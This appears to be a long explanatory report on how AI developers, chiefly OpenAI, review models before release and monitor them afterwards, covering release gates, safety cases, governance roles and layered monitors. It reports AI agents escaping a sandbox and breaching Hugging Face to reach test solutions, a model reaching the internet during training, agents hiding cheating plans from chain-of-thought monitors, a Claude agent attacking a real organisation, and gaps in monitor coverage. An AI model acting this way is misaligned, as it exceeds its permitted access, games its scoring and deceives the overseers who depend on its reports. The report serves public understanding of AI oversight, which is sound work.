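# How AI developers review their own models under pressure to ship

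## What is internal review at an AI developer?

Internal review means that people or systems answerable to an AI developer check its models, updates and releases. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large general-purpose AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, choose the safeguards and decide when customers may use them. Californian and European law now requires some of these companies to document how they do this. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet those rules. In it, the company says that it "may" ask outside experts for their views, and it keeps for itself the decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

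### The stages of a model's life

A model first learns from a very large collection of text, and further rounds of training then shape how it behaves. In one of these rounds, the reinforcement learning run, the model tries tasks and the developer's software adjusts it based on how well it does. Some tasks involve running code or using other software tools, so a model can act on real computers before anyone has proposed to release it.

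OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Such a checkpoint is a release gate, which a model may not pass until a named person or body approves.

During research, the model works in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can reach. OpenAI says it believes its most capable models should train without live internet access because it cannot yet rely on alignment, the tendency of a model to act as its developers intend. Reviewers at this stage can examine the model, its training tasks, the sandbox and the record of the model's actions. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines that cover only reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommended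 that both people and AI agents check the training data, that scoring penalise a model for exploiting flaws in its test environment, and that developers keep transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can edit them before an investigation. The guidelines also discussed safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a given activity with a given model is safe enough. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration in the guidelines, but by November it listed them among the processes it had introduced.

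Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff, often before any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of one long-running model had exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company had paused access. Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (July 2026) that the model had, among other things, hacked its way onto the internet and publicly posted test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. The same week, OpenAI disclosed that models without their usual guardrails had escaped from a test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The break-in affected an outside company even though the public had access to none of these models. Transformer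 counts it as an internal deployment problem, although OpenAI places sandboxed tests in the research stage.

Transformer also describes a slower, still hypothetical danger. Developers increasingly use internal models to write code for later models and to monitor those models, so a faulty model could distort experiments or hide inconvenient results in ways too subtle to notice.

At release, reviewers judge a particular version of the model together with its safeguards, such as automated filters for dangerous requests. Under OpenAI's governance framework, if the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards that reduce the risk enough. When it accepts the risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. A later reviewer can use this record to check the release decision separately from the model.

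After releasing a model, developers retrain it, connect it to new products and learn how people use it. OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, or when it has reason to think the risks have changed. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to revise the formal risk report. It considers no revision necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The new model needs its own report, but under that wording a company that replaces its models quickly has less reason to re-examine those already in use.

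### The vocabulary of testing

Most of the testing follows a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each requires, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies provided for accountability in some form, but nine set out when to run evaluations and eight named conditions for halting development. Companies also rewrite their policies, and Anthropic has since replaced the version METR examined.

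A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a safety framework, that triggers extra safeguards. For instance, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the ability to give a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical", the level at which it could open up an unprecedented route to severe harm. Review of a model near Critical therefore needs to start during development rather than shortly before launch.

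An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, Anthropic measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices answer questions relevant to biological weapons. Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find their weaknesses. OpenAI, for instance, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of a sandbox and reach the internet. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) presents both as ways to inform decisions about training, securing and deploying models.

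Neither kind of test settles such a decision alone. OpenAI treats the ability a model shows in a single round of testing as a lower bound, since better prompting or tools may draw out more. Some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. The company therefore describes the final decision as a holistic judgement of all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. It also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but people still have to decide how much evidence is enough to rule it out.

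The public mostly learns of these judgements through the system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI, for example, includes details of its risk assessments in the system card when it launches a model. The card is the developer's own account of its checks.

A monitor is a system, often an AI model, that reads a model's activity and flags what a person should look at. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports OpenAI's account of a case from September 2026, in which a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

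### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies had to decide who checks whom long before AI developers did, and many of them use the three lines model. It divides duties between people who take risks, people who oversee those risks and people who audit both groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body that maintains the best-known version, issued a revision in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. The revision kept the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

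In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how the model might apply to AI companies. He found no public sign at the time that the large technology companies or smaller research laboratories had adopted it. The roles below follow *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a set of recommendations that draws on his work.

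| Line | Duty | Typical roles at an AI developer | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Build the model and manage its risks day to day | Research teams, up to the head of research; product teams belong here too | Chief executive |
| Second | Advise, monitor and challenge the builders | Risk, legal, compliance, technical safety and security teams, up to the chief risk officer | Board, or its risk committee |
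| Third | Check whether the controls of the other two work | Internal audit, up to the chief audit executive | Board, or its audit committee |

Internal audit is a standing unit that checks whether the company's own controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. The term does not cover every audit that employees carry out. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the estimates of risk that the chief risk officer gives it.

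Technical safety teams are harder to place. The *Standards Profile* puts them in the second line. Schuett is less sure, because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he suggests that companies should arguably avoid giving them the role. In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he observes that the people who develop a model often run the evaluations during its training, although a separate team may test it again before deployment. A safety researcher who helps to train a model and then grades it is doing first-line work, even if their team is formally in the second line.

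The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it. But critics whom Schuett cites object that the people who take risks profit from taking them, that the overseers are too close to those people and often lack the expertise to challenge them, and that several layers of checking can leave nobody feeling responsible. The overseers may also not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better but still thin. One survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany measured how far managers perceived a decline in risk, rather than the decline itself. The model is useful for setting out who should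 check whom, but AI companies that adopt it cannot assume that the checks will work.

### Independence, authority and capacity

An organisation chart omits much of what determines whether a reviewer can do the job. Three properties matter, and a reviewer can have one without the others.

Reviewers' independence depends on who appoints them, pays them and can remove them. Internal reviewers are only partly independent because the company pays them. A safety lead whose manager is also responsible for the launch date has little independence, and less than an auditor whom only the board can dismiss. The IIA's *Governing the internal audit function* treats independence as critical to an auditor's objectivity and credibility.

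Some reviewers can only advise, while others have the authority to veto. The difference may not be visible from outside as long as managers accept the advice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, gives an internal Safety Advisory Group an advisory role. The group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

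Capacity means having enough time to run the tests, staff who can interpret them, and access to the model and its records. Company directors are a standard example of people who lack it, since most serve part-time and depend on the executives they oversee for information. Capacity also costs money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported an OpenAI estimate that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

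Real arrangements mix these properties unevenly. Internal audit has considerable independence but, by design, almost no authority, because auditors who made management decisions would end up auditing their own decisions. Help Net Security reported that under OpenAI's rule for serious alerts, the company's safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity in question if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule gives real authority to people who are less independent because they are close to the work, including researchers who may want the run to continue. A reviewer with a full veto who receives a model two days before launch may not have enough time to determine whether to stop it.

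### Throughput and the cost of delay

Throughput is the amount of work finished in a given time, such as models released, updates shipped or alerts closed. Review takes some of that time. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer requirements slow its releases, and Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to research. Everyone in the company can see a delay as soon as it happens, and the company bears the consequences.

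A missed fault may go undetected for a long time, since developers have discovered some capabilities of their models only well after release. It may also harm someone other than the developer, as the July break-in harmed Hugging Face. The person deciding whether a model is ready therefore weighs a certain, immediate loss to their employer against an uncertain, later harm that may fall on strangers. Schuett argues that because a pause is so expensive, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and may play down worrying results without meaning to. This argument is based on incentives, not on observations of reviewers at work.

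Missing a fault can also hurt the developer. Accidents damage its business and invite lawsuits, so it has selfish reasons to review well. A public failure can also quickly change how a developer weighs review against shipping. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Before such a failure, managers rely mostly on visible numbers, such as the count of closed alerts, which rises even when someone closes an alert wrongly.

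## Who reviews a model before release, and who can stop it?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they choose, decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on the decision and the board can reverse it, but neither has to agree before the model is released.

These rules apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have their own policies, and a reviewer with little power at one developer may have more at another. Some parts are similar. For example, OpenAI notes that its two main review reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But finding out who can stop a release still requires going through a company's procedure step by step.

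### The rules in force

OpenAI works under both its Preparedness Framework and its newer Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the first version of the Preparedness Framework to December 2023. Version 2 followed in April 2025.

The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer framework also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published the newer one. OpenAI refers readers of the newer framework to a one-page appendix in the older one for details of who approves a deployment.

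That appendix may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026.

The delay matters most for models at the Critical threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such model and had not yet worked out the safeguards one would need. Its rule was to halt further development until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and set out the stronger safeguards it required. In November OpenAI released another Critical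 model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI may well have met its own condition by specifying the safeguards in a post. But the SAG reviews each proposed change to the framework, and OpenAI has announced no such procedure for changing a post.

### From test results to a recommendation

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release. It also reviews agents that only its own staff will use, if they substantially advance what such systems can do. An existing model can need another review when OpenAI changes it, for example by letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), or when its abilities rise unexpectedly after a minor update. The SAG decides whether unclear cases need review.

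An unexpected rise in ability is an awkward trigger for a review, because someone has to notice the rise before the review can measure it. OpenAI has underestimated a model's ability before. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave this as the reason it had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff do much of the testing. The company's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists internal testing, red-teaming and outside collaborations. OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and give it the best supporting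 software available. They then send the SAG a Capabilities Report containing the scores and anything that affects how to interpret them.

The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stay below the preset levels, it can recommend taking no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts, a laboratory study or tests by an outside organisation.

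OpenAI explained this split between quick and slow tests by saying that it was deploying better models more often than before and needed tests that would work at that speed. Deep dives check whether the automated tests still measure the right thing, but OpenAI promises them only periodically. OpenAI can therefore release a model with low scores after running only the automated tests. If those tests miss a risk, the SAG will receive a reassuring report and may have no reason to ask for more.

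When a model reaches a threshold, staff prepare a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI can argue that malicious users will be unable to get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. It has restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, for example. The evidence depends on the argument. For instance, red-teamers might measure how much effort it takes to get past the model's refusals, or staff might time how quickly they can fix a newly discovered way around them.

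The report must also address the risk that the model causes harm on its own initiative. Staff might argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, or that the system around it denies it the access it would need. OpenAI suggests testing the monitors by having red-teamers impersonate a harmful agent to see whether they are detected.

OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments may need few new ones and little new stress-testing. Some of the evidence in a Safeguards Report may therefore come from tests with an earlier model, and the SAG has to judge whether that evidence still applies to a more capable one.

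After reading both reports, the SAG can recommend deployment or ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or different conditions of release, such as a smaller group of users. OpenAI does not list simply recommending against release as an option, although strict enough conditions would have the same effect. The SAG must also try to keep further steps "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This requirement is reasonable for any reviewer, but it makes the SAG consider the disruption its advice would cause, which the executives who receive the advice are already well placed to do.

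### The final decision

The SAG sends all of its recommendations to "Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy, and is responsible for funding the safety work the framework requires.

The chief executive appoints the SAG's members and its chair. The chair makes any final decision that the SAG needs, so if the members disagree, the advice that reaches the chief executive may be the view of the chair alone. Members serve for one year, and Leadership may reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid giving unwelcome advice too often. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives.

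Leadership can also decide without the SAG. The SAG must review every deployment that the framework covers, but Leadership does not have to wait for that review. OpenAI says this explicitly, adding that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The rule prevents the SAG from blocking a release by never finishing its review, and it lets the company act within hours if an emergency requires it. OpenAI could have dealt with both problems more narrowly, for example with a deadline for the SAG's advice and an exception for urgent safety measures. It already has a fast track for the SAG to process urgent reports.

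The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above Leadership. OpenAI gives it "visibility into processes", and it can review decisions and require reports. Only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course, so it could delay a release.

The board's power to reverse a decision is the strongest check in the procedure, but the board can use it only if it knows about the decision. OpenAI does not require Leadership to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee before a release, or when Leadership has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. If the directors learn of a problem after release, they can still order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but they could not recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) OpenAI had already published.

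For models in the European Union, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited also has an oversight role. When OpenAI makes a material change to the Frontier Governance Framework, it presents the change to that board and to the SSC, and publishes its reasons within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework is simpler to change, because the SAG recommends a change and Leadership decides. The person who applies the rules for release can therefore also change them, subject to the board.

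OpenAI's November 2026 post on the three stages of a model's life adds little to these powers. OpenAI writes that the SAG "may" review decisions to move a model forward and that the SSC oversees those decisions. The Preparedness Framework already requires the SAG to review covered deployments, so the looser wording matters mainly for steps outside it, such as a small internal trial of a model that does not advance the frontier.

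### Safety cases for training runs

The reports to the SAG are mostly about deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an additional, earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model.

Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied them to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it, and counted training as part of development. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a safety case for a training run would not replace the two reports that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives before release.

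In a safety case, a developer has to explain why its test scores support its conclusion. For example, a team might claim that a model won't be able to escape its sandbox during a training run, and cite a test in which an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, tried to escape and failed. A reviewer could object that the model will be more capable by the end of the run than the checkpoint was. The team would then have to show that the sandbox can hold the stronger model too, or agree to pause the run at intervals and repeat the test.

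OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack sandboxes, The Indian Express reported. It also wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. Otherwise, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would give its developers misleading evidence.

According to the blogger thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines require the argument to cover the training tasks and how the developer scores them, the model's alignment, the monitoring and the remaining risks, as well as the sandbox. They also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. This gives a sceptical colleague a recognised way to object before the run.

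Under OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers would judge the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The head of safety's veto would not extend to the release of the finished model, which they could only advise against.

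How freely the head of safety could use the veto depends partly on who manages that person. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, was to report to her. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relayed these details from a memo that Wired had seen. If Glaese and Jain were both among the approvers of a run, Jain might have to veto a run that her manager supported.

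Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. He may be right, since a reviewer who joins a project early can change the design rather than object to the result. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company also kept a separate Head of Preparedness, who prepares for severe risks. But the people who test models now share a manager with the people who build them, which the three lines model is meant to prevent.

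thezvi would prefer vetoes at several levels, including the board and technical staff, so that the power does not sit with one layer of management. He also worries about the method of listing risks one by one, and doubts that completing OpenAI's whole list would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He still thinks that carrying out the full list would put the company far ahead of its current practice.

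OpenAI says that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour. Tests on the last model may therefore be a poor guide to the next one.

By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers across the industry should similarly have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The company accepts that applying such standards will take some judgement, which leaves open who would decide.

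### One model's route through the gates

If a new OpenAI model could carry out whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, it would meet the High threshold for cybersecurity. The table shows who would then decide at each step, assuming OpenAI follows its September guidelines for the training run.

| Step | Evidence | Who decides | Can one executive decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning run | Safety case, including dissents | Head of research or a vice president, head of safety, chief scientist | Any of them can stop the run, but none can approve it alone |
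| Finding that the model is High | Capabilities Report | SAG, with its chair settling any final decision | Yes, the chair can settle the SAG's view, and Leadership can decide without the SAG |
| Large-scale internal deployment | Safeguards Report on harm by the model itself | Chief executive or designee, with the SAG's advice | Yes |
| Public release | Safeguards Report, now also covering misuse | Chief executive or designee, with the SAG's advice | Yes |
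| Reversal of a decision | Any reports that the SSC has required | Board | No |

The first difficulty could come soon after training, when staff want to use the model to write code. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale" internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but it does not define "large-scale." Fifty engineers could therefore start using the model before the Safeguards Report was finished, if the person deciding considered fifty a small number.

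Suppose the company later plans a public release. Red-teamers find that with a few days' work they can get the model to plan an attack, and the SAG asks for more tests of the safeguards. The chief executive could postpone the launch until the tests are done, offer the model only to vetted customers while they continue, or reject the request and release the model to everyone on the planned date.

Before OpenAI releases a High model to everyone, its rules require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the chief executive cannot concede that the safeguards are inadequate and release it anyway. But the chief executive also has the final say on whether they are adequate, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. An executive who wants to keep the launch date therefore has to dispute the SAG's reading of the evidence, which is usually possible after several days of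 mixed test results.

Some people inside the company could find out about the disagreement. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who thought the release broke the rules could raise a concern. The SSC could ask for the full reports and take the matter to the board.

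The public would know less. For a major deployment, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each category of risk, its reasons for releasing the model and, for a High model, information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to publish what the SAG recommended. OpenAI could therefore publish a system card for this imagined model that fully explains why it considered the model safe but doesn't mention that its own reviewers had asked for more time.

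OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does not have to seek an independent opinion on the evidence it receives, though outside experts might strengthen its position. OpenAI arranges outside tests of a model or its safeguards only if it judges that the deployment warrants them and if good testers are available.

Several other parts of the procedure have no published rule. The framework describes the SAG's members only as leaders from different parts of the company, without naming them or saying how many there are, so some may run teams whose work depends on the release. The framework sets no minimum time for a review, so staff could deliver a Safeguards Report the evening before a launch without breaking its rules. Leadership does not have to give the SAG its reasons for rejecting a recommendation. OpenAI sets no conditions on whom the chief executive may designate to make the final decision,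 so it could be the executive in charge of the product.

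## How do reviewers watch what models do every day?

A release decision covers one version of a model and rests on tests that staff ran beforehand. The model then works for months on tasks that nobody tested, and the developer's own staff often started using it well before release. Reviewers therefore also need to watch models in daily use.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* took this figure from an Anthropic post, which also reported that the company's agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every million decisions, a rate invented for illustration. A test of 10,000 decisions before release would have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but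 at a billion decisions a month, it would occur about a thousand times.

Models may also behave differently in real use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test rather than the task. OpenAI found that these models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less reliable for predicting how often a model would misbehave.

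Google DeepMind has published a plan for monitoring its internal agents and expects the cost of overseeing them to keep rising, according to Tech Policy Press. The publication also reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because, by its own account, it had underestimated the model's ability. The agents reached a database that held solutions to the hacking test they were taking. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

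Monitoring is supposed to catch what tests miss. But if a company decides which models to monitor based on how capable they seemed in tests, a model whose capabilities were underestimated may also go unmonitored.

OpenAI has since widened its coverage. By late October it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that involved a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that OpenAI monitors most work by any model it judges more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model. This lower cut-off allows more margin for error in judging how capable a new model is, but it still depends on that judgment. In November, OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, a rule that is easier to apply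 because it doesn't require an estimate of capability.

### OpenAI's monitoring layers

OpenAI described its expanded system on 29 October 2026. Checks that use little compute scan a great deal of activity, and slower checks that use more compute examine what the first ones flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes in detail four layers, which OpenAI numbers from zero.

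Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small programs that look for suspicious patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. OpenAI designed them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. This sample will include only about one in twenty of the cases the probes miss, but staff can use it to estimate the total. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the next layer.

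In Layer 1, a reviewer model reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. OpenAI is moving towards running these checks at least every 30 minutes on frontier training and Codex.

If the reviewer model flags something, an investigating agent in Layer 2 reconstructs what happened. It can read the available transcripts, run code in an isolated environment and check what an evaluation was for. The purpose matters because a model in a hacking test is supposed to attack its assigned target, and a short extract may not show whether the machine it is attacking is that target. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents, which may need a quick response, and for alignment problems, which may be worth researching even when they pose no immediate danger.

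For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the agent's transcripts with network logs, other system records and information about past incidents. This gives the investigator evidence that does not depend on how the agent described its own actions. The investigator then decides whether to alert a person.

The OpenAI staff responsible for security and for the training run usually receive urgent security alerts within 15 minutes, if the company has switched on paging for that kind of work. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically. But outside frontier training, OpenAI alerts people only during working hours, and it has switched off these alerts for internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). If an agent outside frontier training misbehaved on a Friday evening, it could therefore keep running all weekend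 before anyone looked at the alert, unless an automatic pause stopped it.

OpenAI also monitors some external use of its most capable models, but it does not routinely pass those flagged cases to its own human reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. This may work well when an agent misunderstands its instructions, but it is less useful when the user is misusing the model.

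All this monitoring uses computing power. Constantin reported that OpenAI estimated the extra cost at about 20% in August, when its system used classifiers that sampled every token (a small piece of text that a model processes). Frontier training now skips the probes, so that estimate may be out of date.

Anthropic reports that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work. Soni notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls this figure conservative, because it classified work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work. The figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 20%, because it measures safety's share of research computing power, not the extra resources needed to monitor a particular activity.

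### Watching without teaching concealment

Much of this monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easy to catch. If training then penalizes the model for writing such plans, it may learn to cheat without writing them down. OpenAI says it has seen agents hide their plans this way and continue to exploit the scoring.

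To keep its misalignment monitors useful, OpenAI leaves a model's score unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. OpenAI accepts that if the model earned a high score by cheating, the training will reinforce the cheating. Anthropic similarly says that it does not train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in its training data, Diario TI reports.

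OpenAI's September training guidelines nevertheless recommend scoring that penalises a model for exploiting flaws in its test environment. A developer that wants to follow both practices has to detect the exploit some other way, such as with a check built into the task.

Leaving the score alone also lets training continue during an investigation. This suits a company that wants to keep its training on schedule, but the model may go through many more training steps before anyone decides whether the behaviour is serious.

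### Anthropic's two monitors

Anthropic screens actions on its main internal platform before agents carry them out, usually within seconds. In August, its online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. Blocking an action can prevent harm that an alert 15 minutes later would only report. But as OpenAI points out, blocking actions also limits what researchers can learn about how the model would have behaved without the safeguard.

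A separate offline monitor reads records of what agents have already done, so it can find problems that develop slowly or involve several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which narrows them to about 50 of the most serious for a person to read.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three measures Anthropic uses to track its monitoring: coverage (how much activity the monitors read), latency (how quickly they read it) and escalation rate (how much they pass on for further review). None of these measures the share of bad actions a monitor catches, so a monitor could do well on all three and still miss most serious misbehaviour.

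Coverage varies by type of traffic. The online monitor screens 100% of agents' actions on the main platform, but Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it reviewed some other traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it. A single bad transcript in that traffic had a one in 500 chance of being sampled. According to Diario TI, this traffic included incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's monitoring has also had gaps. METR and the research group Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

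### What the detection times prove

OpenAI tested its new system by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

A replay of a known incident is a weak test. OpenAI strengthened the system because of this incident and knew what the agents had done, so it would have been surprising if the system had missed them. The recording cannot show how the agents would have reacted once people began to interfere, or how many false alarms the same settings would produce on an ordinary day. The margin was also comfortable partly because the original attack was slow. If agents needed only an hour to get from the sandbox to another company's systems, an alert after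 30 minutes would leave responders half an hour to read and understand it and stop the agents.

The September case is better evidence because it happened during live training. A person was reviewing an alert within 18 minutes of a model reaching the internet. Business Today notes that the team could investigate while the run was still under way, and OpenAI then paused its frontier training. In July, OpenAI had taken days to link its agents to the attack.

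This is only one case, though, and OpenAI could report a quick detection because its monitor worked. A case that a monitor misses is recorded only if someone finds it another way, possibly much later. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer during a test. Anthropic disclosed the attack in September, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. A list of detection times that left out such cases would make monitoring look faster than it is.

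When OpenAI announced its new measures in August, its vice president of research, Mia Glaese, called them "by no means sufficient" because the models' abilities were advancing so quickly, Mint's *When AI goes rogue* reported.

### A worked example of alert numbers

In an invented example, a company's agents produce 1,000,000 records a day, 10 of which show serious misbehaviour. A monitor catches 90% of the serious records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day.

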